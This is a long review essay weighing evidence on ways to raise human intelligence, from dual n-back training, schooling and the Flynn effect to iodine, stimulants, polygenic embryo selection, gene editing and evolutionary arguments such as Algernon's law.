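The best-known exercise is the dual n-back. Every three seconds a square appears in one of eight positions on a screen while a voice reads out a letter. In 2-back, the player presses one key if the square is where it was two steps earlier, and another if the letter is the same as it was then. Typically, a player who gets more than 90 per cent right moves up to 3-back, and one who gets less than 70 per cent right moves down.

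In *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008), Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues reported that a working memory exercise raised fluid intelligence, the ability to reason and solve new problems without relying on earlier knowledge. Participants practised for about 25 minutes a day over 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, and took a test of pattern puzzles before and after. They improved more than people who had not trained, and those who trained for more days gained more.

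Redick and colleagues put the effect at 0.68 standard deviations, a surprisingly large gain from at most eight hours of practice. That would be about ten IQ points if the participants varied as much as the general population, but they were students at the University of Bern, who probably varied less. The result attracted a lot of attention, and companies began to sell the exercise.

The main result combined four small studies, some with only seven or eight people in a group, and they did not all use the same test. Redick and colleagues point out that two of the four found no significant gain, and only the 17-day study showed a clear one. Participants in that study had ten minutes for 29 puzzles, while those in the 19-day study had twenty minutes for the same test. With only ten minutes, participants could have raised their scores by working faster or skipping hard puzzles sooner, as well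 as by reasoning better.

### Why the control group matters

People who take a test twice usually do better the second time, so a study of training needs a control group that also takes both tests. Jaeggi and colleagues used a passive control group, which took both tests but did nothing in between. The trained participants had come in day after day for what they may well have believed was good for their brains, and that alone might have made them try harder on the second test. An active control group spends the same time on something equally demanding that shouldn't affect the ability in question.

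Redick and colleagues ran a study with both an active and a no-training control group. Twenty-four young adults did 20 sessions of dual n-back. Another 29 did 20 sessions of a visual search task, in which they had half a second to find an F among Es and Ts and then said which way it faced. Another 20 did no training. The experimenters didn't tell the participants that this was a training study. Everyone took 17 tests, including eight of fluid intelligence, at the start, middle and end.

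Both trained groups got much better at what they practised, but neither improved more than the untrained group on any of the 17 tests. The dual n-back group didn't even improve on two other tests of working memory. Yet 10 of the 23 n-back players who answered a survey said the study had changed how they went about their daily activities, compared with 5 of the 49 other participants. One said it had improved their ability to multitask, but neither trained group improved more than the untrained group on the three tests that measured multitasking.

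The experiment was big enough to cast serious doubt on an effect as large as the original one, but not to rule out a small one. By a rough calculation, comparing 24 people with 29 on a single test gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Combining several tests makes a small effect somewhat easier to detect, but Redick and colleagues found no effect in the combined scores either.

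Other researchers have had similar results. In *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, the control group practised tracking moving objects. Participants' gains on the trained tasks lasted at least six months but did not transfer to anything else. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* (Clark, Lawlor-Savage and Goghari, 2017) compared six weeks of online memory training with training in processing speed and with no training. Its results also favoured no effect.

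### The pooled evidence and the defenders' reply

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, giving more weight to the larger ones, so it can detect effects that a single study would miss. Redick and colleagues describe an early one that found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations on tests of nonverbal ability. The gain was 0.38 in the 12 comparisons with an untreated control group and zero in the 10 with a treated control group.

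*Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) extended this to 145 comparisons from 87 publications. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (2023) puts the gains in that analysis at about 0.8 standard deviations on tasks like the trained ones, about 0.3 on other tests of working memory, and less than 0.1 on tests of far transfer. The benefit shrank as the tests became less like the training, as Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected.

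Defenders of n-back training, including Jaeggi, disagree with critics about the size of the effect and the reason for it. The defenders pooled 24 comparisons and found an average gain of 0.24 standard deviations in fluid intelligence, or 3.6 IQ points. Critics reanalysed the data and found a gain of 0.13 standard deviations. The two sides then argued about which studies to include and whether to count the same control group more than once.

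The defenders also have a good argument about control groups. If extra attention from experimenters raises scores, active control groups should improve more than passive ones. In the defenders' data, the active groups improved slightly less, and in the four studies that had both kinds, the two did about equally well. Studies with passive controls reported larger effects, but only because their trained participants improved more. Those studies also tended to pay people less and to take place outside the United States. Either difference might explain the larger effects, since nobody randomly assigned studies to a type of control.

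This makes it unlikely that attention alone produced the gains, but expectation could still have contributed. Participants who know they are in the group meant to improve may try harder on the final test, and comparing them with people who did nothing can't correct for this. Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2021), in *The Mindset of Intelligence Is Not a Contributor of Placebo Effects*, found that people who believed intelligence can grow gained no more from training than people who believed it is fixed. However, the training lasted only an hour, so this is weak evidence about programmes that last weeks.

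Another defence is that training works only for those who get good at it. When Jaeggi and colleagues trained children in 2011, they found no overall gain in fluid intelligence, but the half who improved most on the exercise did gain. *Working memory training shows immediate and long-term effects on cognitive performance* reports no significant transfer when another group of children was split the same way. Even if the split had shown transfer, training may not have been the cause, because the children who improved most may have differed from the others beforehand, for example in how hard they were willing to try.

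Gobet and Sala describe the broadest summary, *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala and colleagues, 2019). It combines 14 meta-analyses, with 21,968 participants in total, and covers working memory training, video games, music lessons, chess and exercise games. Training did produce near transfer. The average far transfer for each kind of training initially ranged from 0.04 to 0.19 standard deviations, but this fell to between −0.03 and 0.02 after the researchers kept only studies with active controls and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The results also varied hardly more than chance would produce, so there was no sign that a few programmes worked while the rest did not.

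Gobet and Sala's conclusion that far-transfer effects "do not exist" goes a little too far, since it can only cover the kinds and amounts of training that people have tried, and most programmes are fairly short. Positive results also continue to appear. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving fluid intelligence of children through working memory training*, reported gains after 20 days, but each group had only 20 children and the control group did no training. The evidence is very strong that a few weeks of mental exercise does not usefully raise general intelligence.

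### What a year of school adds

School lasts far longer than any brain-training programme and covers much more. People who spend more years in education score higher on intelligence tests, partly because children with higher scores stay in education for longer. Researchers cannot randomly assign children to different amounts of schooling, so they look for situations that come close to random assignment.

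Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 42 sets of data with more than 600,000 participants. They used three kinds of study:

| What researchers compared | Gain per extra year of education | After correction for publication bias | Average age when tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with similar test scores in childhood but different amounts of education | 1.2 IQ points | 1.1 | 63 |
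| People affected and not affected by a change in school policy | 2.1 | 1.4 | 48 |
| Children born on either side of the cutoff date for starting school | 5.2 | 4.2 | 10 |

A Norwegian reform shows how the second kind works. In the 1960s Norway added two years to compulsory schooling, but municipalities made the change at different times. Boys of the same age therefore had to stay at school longer in some places than in others, for reasons unrelated to their intelligence. Nearly all of them later took the same intelligence test when the army called them up.

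Places that made the change early might have differed from the rest in other ways, such as wealth. Researchers can allow for this by comparing how much each place changed over the same period. These figures are invented:

| | Rise in average schooling | Rise in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Town that made the change | 0.5 years | 1.6 points |
| Town that had not yet made it | 0.2 years | 0.5 points |
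| Difference | 0.3 years | 1.1 points |

The reform added only 0.3 years of schooling on average because most boys would have stayed on anyway. Those 0.3 years came with 1.1 extra IQ points, so a full year adds 1.1 / 0.3, or about 3.7 points. Christian Brinch and Taryn Galloway found the same effect in the real data in 2012.

The method assumes that the reform affected scores only by keeping boys in school longer. If the towns also hired better teachers that year, the estimate would be too high. The estimate also doesn't cover boys who would have stayed on without the reform, so an extra year of university might raise scores by more or less than 3.7 points.

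The other kinds of study also have weaknesses. A childhood test measures ability imperfectly, so two people with the same score may still have differed in ways that affected how long they stayed in education. The studies of cutoff dates, which compare children of almost the same age in different school years, find the largest gains, but nobody has checked whether those gains last into adulthood. Many of the tests in these studies also covered subjects that schools teach, such as reading and arithmetic. A year of school raised scores by 6.2 points on those tests, compared with 3.8 on others.

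Still, all three methods show that schooling raises scores, and the gain seems to last. It was no smaller at 71 than at 18 in the studies of policy changes, but it shrank from about 2.2 points at 18 to 0.5 at 83 in those that controlled for childhood scores. Gains from preschool programmes tend to fade by early adulthood. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suggest that longer schooling may lead people into more complex jobs, which keep their minds in practice.

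Multiplying any of these figures by twelve years of school would be a mistake, because later years may add less than earlier ones. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study that had tested whether they do.

### What schooling raises

A higher IQ score could reflect a rise in g, the common factor behind scores on different tests, or in several separate skills. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob couldn't tell which, because nearly all the studies they analyzed measured effects on individual tests. They found gains on tests of reasoning and memory as well as on tests of knowledge, so schooling does more than teach facts. But schools also teach children to concentrate and to think about abstract questions, and either could raise scores on many tests without changing g.

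Researchers can distinguish gains in g from other gains because some tests reflect g more than others. In Redick and colleagues' data, one set of pattern puzzles correlated with g at 0.71, while a test of how quickly people compare strings of letters correlated at 0.21. If schooling raised g by ten points, scores should rise by about seven points on the puzzles and two on the letter test. Gains that follow a different pattern must have come at least partly from something other than g.

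In 2015, Stuart Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary tested whether education raises general intelligence, known as g, or only particular skills. They studied 1,091 people who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and ten varied tests at about 70. They compared a statistical model in which education raised g, which then raised all the scores, with others in which education raised particular scores directly. The model with only direct effects fitted best. People with more education did better on some tests than their childhood scores predicted, but not in the pattern that a rise in g would produce.

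This is the best direct evidence that schooling improves particular skills, but it comes from one generation in one part of Scotland, and the researchers could adjust for earlier ability using only one childhood test. The result also matters less if Godfrey Thomson was right that g only summarises many small abilities, because there would then be no single ability for schools to raise.

### The Flynn effect

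Average IQ scores rose in many countries during the twentieth century, typically by about three points a decade. This is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in 14 countries in 1987. On a test of pattern puzzles, the average score of young Dutch men rose by about 20 points in 30 years. Test makers reset the average to 100 whenever they update a test, which hides the rise.

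Taken at face value, a gain of 30 IQ points in a century would mean that the average person of a hundred years ago would score 70 today, lower than about 98 percent of people. Flynn found this impossible to believe, and so do most psychologists, since people at the time ran businesses and followed the rules of complicated sports. He argued that modern life had taught people to classify things and reason about abstractions. For example, someone in 1900 who was asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common might have said that you use one to hunt the other, while the answer that earns full marks is that both are mammals.

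The pattern of gains partly supports him. Scores rose a lot on pattern puzzles and on questions about what two things have in common, but much less on vocabulary and arithmetic. In 2004 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues compared older and newer results on several sets of tests and concluded that a rise in the underlying abilities could not fully explain the gains. But pattern puzzles are among the best single measures of g, so a rise in g might well produce a large gain on them. Anyone who thinks g rose has to explain why vocabulary scores, which also reflect g strongly, rose so little.

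Schooling also increased greatly over the century and could explain some of the rise. Whatever the cause, the Flynn effect shows that scores on a good test of reasoning can rise a lot without an equally large gain in general intelligence.

### Teaching a mind and changing how it learns

These results suggest that a trainer can improve what a mind knows and practises without changing how it learns. The clearest example is the dual n-back. One participant in Redick and colleagues' study reached 10-back, partly by grouping the items in threes and picturing each letter inside its square. Those strategies are useful for little besides the dual n-back. They don't seem to fully explain the participant's success, though, because people who did badly reported similar ones.

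The same study offers some evidence on whether training made people learn faster. Everyone took the 17 tests three times, so anyone who had become a faster learner should have improved more from one session to the next. The n-back group improved no more than the others. But this is a crude measure of learning speed, since the sessions were weeks apart and nobody was trying to learn the tests.

The evidence from schooling is much less clear. Reading is a skill, but it also lets a child learn from books, which changes how the child learns almost everything else. Teaching someone the Hungarian method makes them better at thinking about one kind of problem. A school that taught enough such methods could improve its pupils' thinking across a wide range of problems, even if their g stayed the same.

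Most studies of schooling measure what people can do, not how quickly they learn something new, so the claim that schooling doesn't change people's ability to learn is still largely a guess. Researchers could test it the next time a country lengthens compulsory schooling in some regions before others. They could teach people from both kinds of region an unfamiliar skill unrelated to the curriculum, and measure how much practice each group needed. If those with the extra schooling learned faster, it would be strong evidence that schooling can improve people's ability to learn as well as their skills.

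## Raising human intelligence by drugs, nutrition and genes

Schooling improves people's thinking through what they learn, whereas drugs, nutrients and genes act on the brain itself, so they might change how well it learns. Researchers have to distinguish repairing a brain that lacked something from improving a healthy one. A treatment that corrects a deficiency may not help a healthy brain, just as glasses don't help someone with normal sight.

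### Iodine

The body uses iodine to make thyroid hormones, and a fetus's brain can't develop normally without them. *Maternal Iodine Status During Pregnancy and Child Neurodevelopment* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the fetus's thyroid starts working at about 18 to 20 weeks, and until then the mother has to supply the hormones. A severe iodine shortage can cause lifelong disability, and a milder one can lower the child's intelligence.

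*Iodine and Mental Development of Children 5 Years Old and Under* (2013) reports that early estimates of the damage from iodine deficiency ranged from 8 to 13.5 IQ points. Many of the older studies compared villages with more and less iodine, which may also have differed in wealth or schooling, so experiments are better evidence. In one experiment, pregnant women received either a single large dose of iodine or a placebo. Children in the iodine group later averaged 115 on a mental test, compared with 103 in the placebo group. Bougma, Aboud and colleagues first overstated the average effect of iodine supplements because they had confused two measures of spread, and they published a *Correction* (2014). The corrected average was a gain of 0.50 standard deviations, or 7.5 IQ points. The average for the two randomised trials was almost the same, at 0.48 standard deviations.

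American manufacturers began adding iodine to salt in 1924. *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency* (Feyrer, Politi and Weil, 2017) uses military data from the two world wars to compare people born before and after the change, in places naturally rich and poor in iodine. It estimates that iodised salt raised IQ by about 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the population. Averaged over everyone, that is nearly 4 points, or about a decade of the Flynn effect. Iodised salt also increased deaths from thyroid disease, mostly among older people in deficient areas.

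The benefit seems to stop once people have enough iodine. Luo and colleagues found that children of mothers with low iodine scored 0.22 standard deviations lower on cognitive tests, though these mothers may differ from others in other ways that affect their children's scores. Scores peaked at a moderate intake, but the evidence that they fall at higher intakes is weak. *Iodine*, a review for the 2023 Nordic nutrition guidelines, found no clear evidence that supplements help the children of mildly deficient mothers.

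Starting later may also help less. *Diet and the Developing Brain* describes four studies of iodine-deficient adolescents. Three found gains in nonverbal IQ, but there was little sign that memory or attention improved, as they should have if g had risen. Some of these studies had poorly matched groups, so even the gains in nonverbal IQ are uncertain.

### Stimulants

Many experiments on modafinil, a drug for narcolepsy, tested sleep-deprived people. Mihailov and Savulescu (2018) point out in *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* that preserving normal performance in bad conditions is different from improving on it. They report that a nap preserves sleep-deprived people's performance better than modafinil or amphetamine does.

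Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, combined 47 studies of people who were not short of sleep. The effects are in standard deviations:

| Drug | Overall effect | Functions that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 0.12 | Updating what is in memory (0.28) |
| Methylphenidate | 0.21 | Recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), resisting an automatic response (0.27) |
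| Dextroamphetamine | None found | None found |

An effect of 0.21 would lift an average person above about 58 per cent of the population. It would equal 3 points on an IQ test, but most of these experiments measured narrower functions, so the figure is not a gain in IQ.

Modafinil's effect on memory updating could easily be chance (p = .03). If researchers tested a useless drug on eight separate functions, they would find at least one difference this significant about one time in five. The evidence that methylphenidate improves recall is much stronger (p = .0002). Caviola and Faber (2015), in *Pills or Push-Ups?*, cite a similar gain of 0.45 when people had to remember something over long intervals, but only 0.20 over short ones. Methylphenidate may therefore help the brain store memories. That would be useful before an exam, but it isn't the same as reasoning better. Mihailov and Savulescu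 note that most studies of modafinil found no effect on problem-solving.

Mihailov and Savulescu describe a harder test, in which amateurs played chess against a computer after taking modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or a placebo. All three drugs raised average scores by a similar amount, 3 to 4 percentage points. Players on the drugs also thought for longer in the middle of the game, so they may have played better only because they stopped rushing. Methylphenidate also made people spend longer on each problem in the knapsack study, but the extra effort didn't improve their answers.

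People who start with lower scores seem to benefit more. Caviola and Faber explain this with an upside-down U curve, in which performance is best at a medium level of brain chemicals such as dopamine. A drug that raises the level helps someone below the peak and harms someone already at it. Several studies have found that methylphenidate improved working memory in people who were poor at it and impaired it in people who were good at it.

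Part of this pattern could come from how researchers sort people. Someone who scores badly on the placebo day may have slept poorly or been unlucky, and would probably do better on another day with or without a drug. Researchers can avoid this problem by sorting people with a separate test beforehand. But if the curve is right, stimulants are least useful to those who already think best, the people a programme would most want to improve.

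### Whether every gain has a cost

*The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* (Colzato, Hommel and Beste, 2020) argues that the brain has limited capacity, so improving one function is likely to impair another. Concentrating on a task, for example, makes it easier to miss something important outside it. The paper reports that methylphenidate makes it easier to hold on to an idea but harder to revise it, and that modafinil can make sleep-deprived people overconfident about their performance.

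Their clearest example comes from transcranial direct current stimulation, which passes a weak current through electrodes on the scalp. In 2013 Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh found that stimulating one part of the brain helped people learn numerical material but made their use of it less automatic. Stimulating another part had the opposite effects. In the first case, a test of learning speed alone would have shown only the benefit. Mihailov and Savulescu cite a meta-analysis that found a small gain from combining stimulation of the front of the brain with working memory training, far short of a gain in general intelligence.

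A trade-off between two mental functions doesn't show that a brain's total capacity is fixed. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so some brains must have more capacity than others. If all brains had the same capacity and only divided it differently, high scores on one test would tend to go with low scores on others. Iodine seems to raise total capacity in children who would otherwise go without iodine, while stimulants may mostly change how an adult brain divides its capacity. A trial of any enhancer should therefore test several functions, including ones it isn't supposed to affect.

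### Choosing among embryos

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body and transfer an embryo to the womb. Before the transfer, a laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, a prediction of a trait made by adding up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. Researchers estimate those effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. Parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score.

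The expected gain over choosing at random is about

i(n) × 15 × r × √½

where n is the number of embryos and r is the correlation between the score and IQ. Suppose the score accounts for 5 per cent of the variation in IQ, so r² is 0.05 and r is about 0.22. Predicted IQs then have a standard deviation of 15 × 0.22, or about 3.4 points, across the population. Embryos with the same parents differ less. As The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains, the calculation has to allow for the smaller genetic variation among siblings. Multiplying by √½ does this, and brings the standard deviation down to about 2.4 points.

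The last term, i(n), is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve is expected to be above the average, in standard deviations. For ten draws it is 1.54, so the gain is 1.54 × 2.4, or about 3.7 points. The table gives the gain for this score and two better ones:

| Embryos | i(n) | r² = 0.05 | r² = 0.19 | r² = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
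| 10 | 1.54 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.9 | 11.6 | 15.3 |

(The 3.6 in the table is the same gain, calculated without rounding at each step.) Using ten times as many embryos increases the gain by less than two thirds. The right-hand column is close to a ceiling calculated in *Embryo selection*, an analysis by Gwern Branwen. Common genetic variants explain about a third of the variation in intelligence scores, so selecting among ten embryos with even a perfect genetic score based on those variants would gain about 9 points.

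In 2019, Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 IQ points from choosing among five embryos and 3 from choosing among ten, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). Both estimates are close to the formula's results. Actual gains would be smaller, because the chosen embryo may not lead to a birth.

Companies now claim much more. Stein (2026) reports in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* that Herasight screens embryos for IQ among other traits. In September 2026 its competitor Nucleus Genomics announced a model that it said could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". The 14 points are the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Parents who would otherwise have picked an embryo at random should expect to gain half of that, about 7 points, as the company acknowledges in its white paper.

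The 7 points follow from the formula if the score explains 19 per cent of the variation in ability among siblings, as Nucleus reports. Nucleus got this figure from about 40,000 siblings in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Siblings are the right people to test because they usually grow up in the same home. Among unrelated people, a variant that is more common in regions with good schools, for example, can appear to raise intelligence when it does nothing, and it would be useless for choosing between two embryos who will grow up in the same home. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes how some early studies mistook such variants for causes of intelligence.

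There are still reasons to be cautious about the figure. The intelligence test gives people two minutes to answer up to 13 questions, so the polygenic score may partly predict speed. Such a short test is also unreliable, and Nucleus adjusted its result upwards to allow for this. For example, if 60 per cent of the variation in test scores were real and the rest noise, a polygenic score that explained 11 per cent of the variation in test scores would explain 19 per cent of the variation in underlying ability. This correction is standard, but it depends on a good estimate of the noise. The siblings all had European ancestry, and polygenic scores usually predict less well in other populations.

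A week before the announcement, an American advertising watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that its service could accurately identify the embryo with the highest IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. The decision predated the new model, but the same objection applies to it. If the score explains 19 per cent of the variation among siblings, the higher-scoring of two embryos will be the more intelligent only about 64 per cent of the time. If the highest-scoring of ten embryos is chosen, there is nearly a one in four chance that it will be no more intelligent than the family's average. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine's ethics and practice committees called such screening "unproven" and said clinics should not use it yet.

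Nobody will be able to check the prediction against the children themselves for some time, because Nucleus began scoring embryos in 2025 and the oldest children chosen this way are still babies.

### Editing many variants

Embryo selection can only choose among the gene combinations that two parents produce, whereas editing could add helpful variants that neither parent has. Suppose 10,000 variants affect intelligence equally, and each has a helpful and an unhelpful version that are equally common. Everyone has two copies of each, so an average person has 10,000 helpful copies out of 20,000. If these variants together account for a third of the variation in IQ, each helpful copy adds about 0.12 points. A hundred successful edits would then add 12 points, more than parents could gain by using a perfect genetic score to choose the best of ten embryos.

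Editors would first have to know which variants are causal. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so a variant with no effect that sits close to a helpful one will also predict higher intelligence. This doesn't matter for embryo selection, because an embryo with the variant that has no effect usually has the helpful one too. But editing the variant that has no effect would achieve nothing. If only a quarter of the hundred edits changed causal variants, the gain would be 3 points.

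Most genes also affect more than one trait. Some genes linked to intelligence help control cell growth, so changing them might affect the risk of cancer. There may also be a reason evolution has not already made the helpful versions universal, an idea known as Algernon's law.

The sums also can't be right for very large changes. By the same arithmetic, someone with all 20,000 helpful copies would have an IQ of about 1,300, which has no meaning on a scale defined by comparison with other people. Researchers estimated the effects from people with fairly ordinary mixtures of variants, and nobody knows how far beyond that range the effects would keep adding up.

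Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* relies heavily on this kind of extrapolation. He wants to create many people seven standard deviations above average, a level reached by about one person in a trillion, because he thinks nobody alive can solve the problem of building AI safely. Existing polygenic scores explain at least 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, a correlation of about a third. From this he calculates that a genome whose score was 10 standard deviations above average would raise IQ by more than 3 standard deviations, or 50 points. But choosing the best of ten embryos raises the score by only about one standard deviation, and probably nobody has ever had a score that high. The gain would also be smaller if part of the 12 per cent reflects social circumstances rather than biology.

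Gene editing in adults would have to reach billions of brain cells. Benson-Tilsen notes that many cells would not receive the edits, that editing tools damage DNA, and that many of the relevant genes act in childhood. His optimistic guess is that adults could gain at most 2 or 3 standard deviations. For embryos, the main obstacle is giving the DNA the right chemical marks, which control when genes switch on. A fertilised egg needs these marks, and nobody can yet reliably give them to a cell with a heavily altered genome.

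The table shows how far people have tried the main methods in his survey, both genetic and non-genetic:

| Method | Use in people so far |
|---|---|
| Better tools, ways of thinking and ways of working together | Everyday use |
| Choosing among embryos | Clinics offer it, with no results yet on the children's intelligence |
| Editing many variants in embryos or adult brains | None |
| Molecules that restore a childlike ability to learn | None known to raise intelligence |
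| Millions of electrodes linking distant parts of a brain | Implants with under 10,000 connections, for patients |
| Electrical links between two brains | Very simple signals, sent from outside the skull |
| Links to brain tissue grown in a laboratory | None |
| Transplanting large numbers of neurons | Small transplants to treat disease or injury |
| Emulating a brain on a computer | None |

Benson-Tilsen dismisses drugs and brain training as "weaksauce", which fits the evidence, but there is almost no evidence in people for or against the methods he prefers. He calls the genetic ones "copy nature's work" because researchers can find out which genomes tend to produce capable brains without understanding how, much as a breeder selects sheepdogs by how well they herd.

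Legal and ethical limits make large trials of these methods unlikely soon. Healthy volunteers have no illness that could justify a serious risk, and embryos can't consent. Errors in an edited embryo could also pass to its descendants. Many countries ban starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In 2019, a Chinese court sentenced the scientist He Jiankui to three years in prison after three children were born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Embryo selection is legal in the United States, but *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* notes that professional societies have warned against using it yet. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* calls for regulation and mentions the film *Gattaca*, in which society divides into genetic haves and have-nots. Iodine trials are limited too,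 because researchers can't ethically withhold iodine from severely deficient pregnant women now that they know the harm.

### Which methods could keep improving

Iodine can't keep raising intelligence, because the gain ends once the deficiency is corrected. Stimulants don't seem able to either, because beyond some dose, taking more worsens anyone's performance. Researchers might find a better drug, but they can't learn how from the existing ones.

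In principle, better scores could increase the gain from each round of selection or editing, and the process could be repeated every generation. If each round added 7 points, a gain of 50 would take seven generations, or about 175 years. Speeding up science with Good's "specially bred men and women" would therefore take a very long time.

Benson-Tilsen hopes to fit many rounds of selection into a few months by recombining and selecting cells in a laboratory. Nobody has yet produced a child this way. The method would shorten the selection but not the wait for results, because a child has to reach about ten before an IQ test predicts adult scores well. A team that selected its first embryos in 2027 would not have good evidence about what to change in the next round until 2038, when it could test the children at ten. In contrast, researchers can compare drugs within weeks, and AI developers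 can train and test a new model within months.

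## What human differences and human evolution say about design

The brains of the slowest and the cleverest people look almost identical. One might infer that only a small change of design separates an average mind from a brilliant one, and that another small change would produce a mind far better than anyone's. If so, engineers who built a machine at the bottom of the human range should soon be able to build one smarter than the cleverest people.

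### Better copies of the same design

In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Katja Grace (2015) argues that this inference is wrong, because the most able people may just be better copies of a design that everyone shares. She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike, though some reach a few hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. Someone is building their own car, which is still slower than any in the yard. They might expect that once it reaches 2 miles an hour, it will soon go as fast as a rocket.

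A person's intelligence may be limited by a fault that is easy to fix, because the brain already contains nearly all the design work that a smarter brain needs. Correcting iodine deficiency, for example, can raise a child's IQ without teaching anyone how to build a better brain. Similarly, a mechanic could mend a slow car's broken fuel tank in an afternoon, but turning a home-made car into a rocket car, which requires much more design work, might take two centuries.

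Grace also points out that a dead person's brain can look very similar to a living one. AI passed the level of a dead human years ago, but this was no sign that it would soon pass a living one. A commenter objected that dead brains lack electrical activity, which matters most. Grace agreed and said this was her point, since brains can look alike and still differ in the ways that matter.

Harmful mutations could explain why people vary so much even though they share one design. Each child has some new ones, and natural selection removes them slowly, because people who carry more of them tend to leave fewer descendants. The number that people carry, called the mutation load, settles at the level where new mutations arise as fast as selection removes them.

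Suppose each child has one new harmful mutation on average, and selection removes 1 per cent of the existing ones every generation. The average number per person settles at 100, because selection then removes one per generation, as many as arise. Chance makes the number vary, so about two thirds of people have between 90 and 110. If each mutation lowers IQ by one point, this alone produces a standard deviation of 10 points, compared with 15 for all causes together.

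These figures are invented, but the same reasoning works with others. The spread depends on how often mutations arise, how much harm they do and how fast selection removes them, so it would be just as wide if improving the design took a million years of research. Grace allows that the spread would be informative if the harm from a typical mutation reflected how hard it is to design a small improvement. That seems unlikely in general, since breaking a machine is usually much easier than improving it.

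Grace offers no genetic data, so it remains unclear how much of the range in human intelligence comes from harmful mutations. They may not be the main cause, since common genetic variants explain about a third of the variation in intelligence scores and selection tends to keep seriously harmful mutations rare. Her conclusion doesn't depend on their being the main cause, because choosing the better of two common versions of a gene takes no new design either.

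The reader who objected to the point about dead brains also suggested that computers might quickly become better copies of an existing design, and that one design might allow a wider range of ability than people show. Grace replied that with so much effort going into AI, it would be strange to have a good design and only broken copies of it. Something like this happened later, when developers had a good design in the Transformer but made their models too large for their training data. But by Gundlach and colleagues' rough estimates, correcting that mistake saved far less compute than switching from LSTMs to Transformers.

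### Algernon's law

Mutation load may explain why most people fall short of what the human design allows, but it doesn't explain why the design isn't better. Yudkowsky (1996) proposed in *Algernon's Law* that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The law is named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically enhanced intelligence doesn't last.

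Human brains have grown enormously in recent evolution. If a simple mutation could have made them much better without any drawback, some ancestor would probably have had it and passed it on, and by now everyone would have it. A simple improvement that nobody has therefore probably has a drawback. Hills and Hertwig, in *Why Aren’t We Smarter Already*, similarly ask why, if a better memory is always an advantage, people have not already evolved the seemingly trivial molecular changes that would improve it.

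*The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) gives figures for how long a helpful mutation takes to spread from one in 10,000 people to half the population. A mutation that raises fitness (roughly, the number of surviving offspring) by 10 per cent takes about 92 generations, or 2,300 years. One that raises fitness by only 0.1 per cent takes 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years. A slightly helpful mutation may therefore still be spreading, or may never have had the chance to start.

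Yudkowsky compares his rule to Murphy's law, which engineers keep in mind without treating it as a law of physics, and he lists several exceptions himself. Mutation load is another exception. Removing a hundred mutations from one person would not be a simple change, and natural selection can't remove them from everybody because new ones keep occurring. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* makes this point and suggests selecting more strongly than evolution did, for example by choosing among embryos.

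### When people can improve on evolution

Bostrom and Sandberg turn the rule into a question, the "evolutionary optimality challenge". Anyone who proposes an enhancement should explain why people have not already evolved it. If there is no good explanation, the enhancement probably has a hidden drawback. They accept three kinds of answer.

Evolution may not have produced a change that would help people now, because conditions have changed. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and about 60 per cent in newborns. When food was scarce, a brain that needed more energy could be fatal, and a larger head made birth more dangerous. Many people now have plenty of food, and doctors can deliver a baby by caesarean section. This would explain why a treatment that made the brain grow slightly more before birth could be beneficial today even though evolution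 had not already produced the same change.

That removes one reason to expect the treatment to fail, but the gain might still be small. Bostrom and Sandberg put the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability at about 0.33. Even if this correlation exists entirely because larger brains improve cognitive ability, a brain one standard deviation larger than average would add only about 5 IQ points. Drugs that let people sleep less don't meet the challenge as easily, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands its other functions.

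The demands on the brain have changed too. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of the argument, suggests that fairly minor changes to the brain might greatly improve mathematics and literacy, because there has been little natural selection for those skills in particular. The changes might leave less brain tissue for smell or for navigating by landmarks, which many people would accept.

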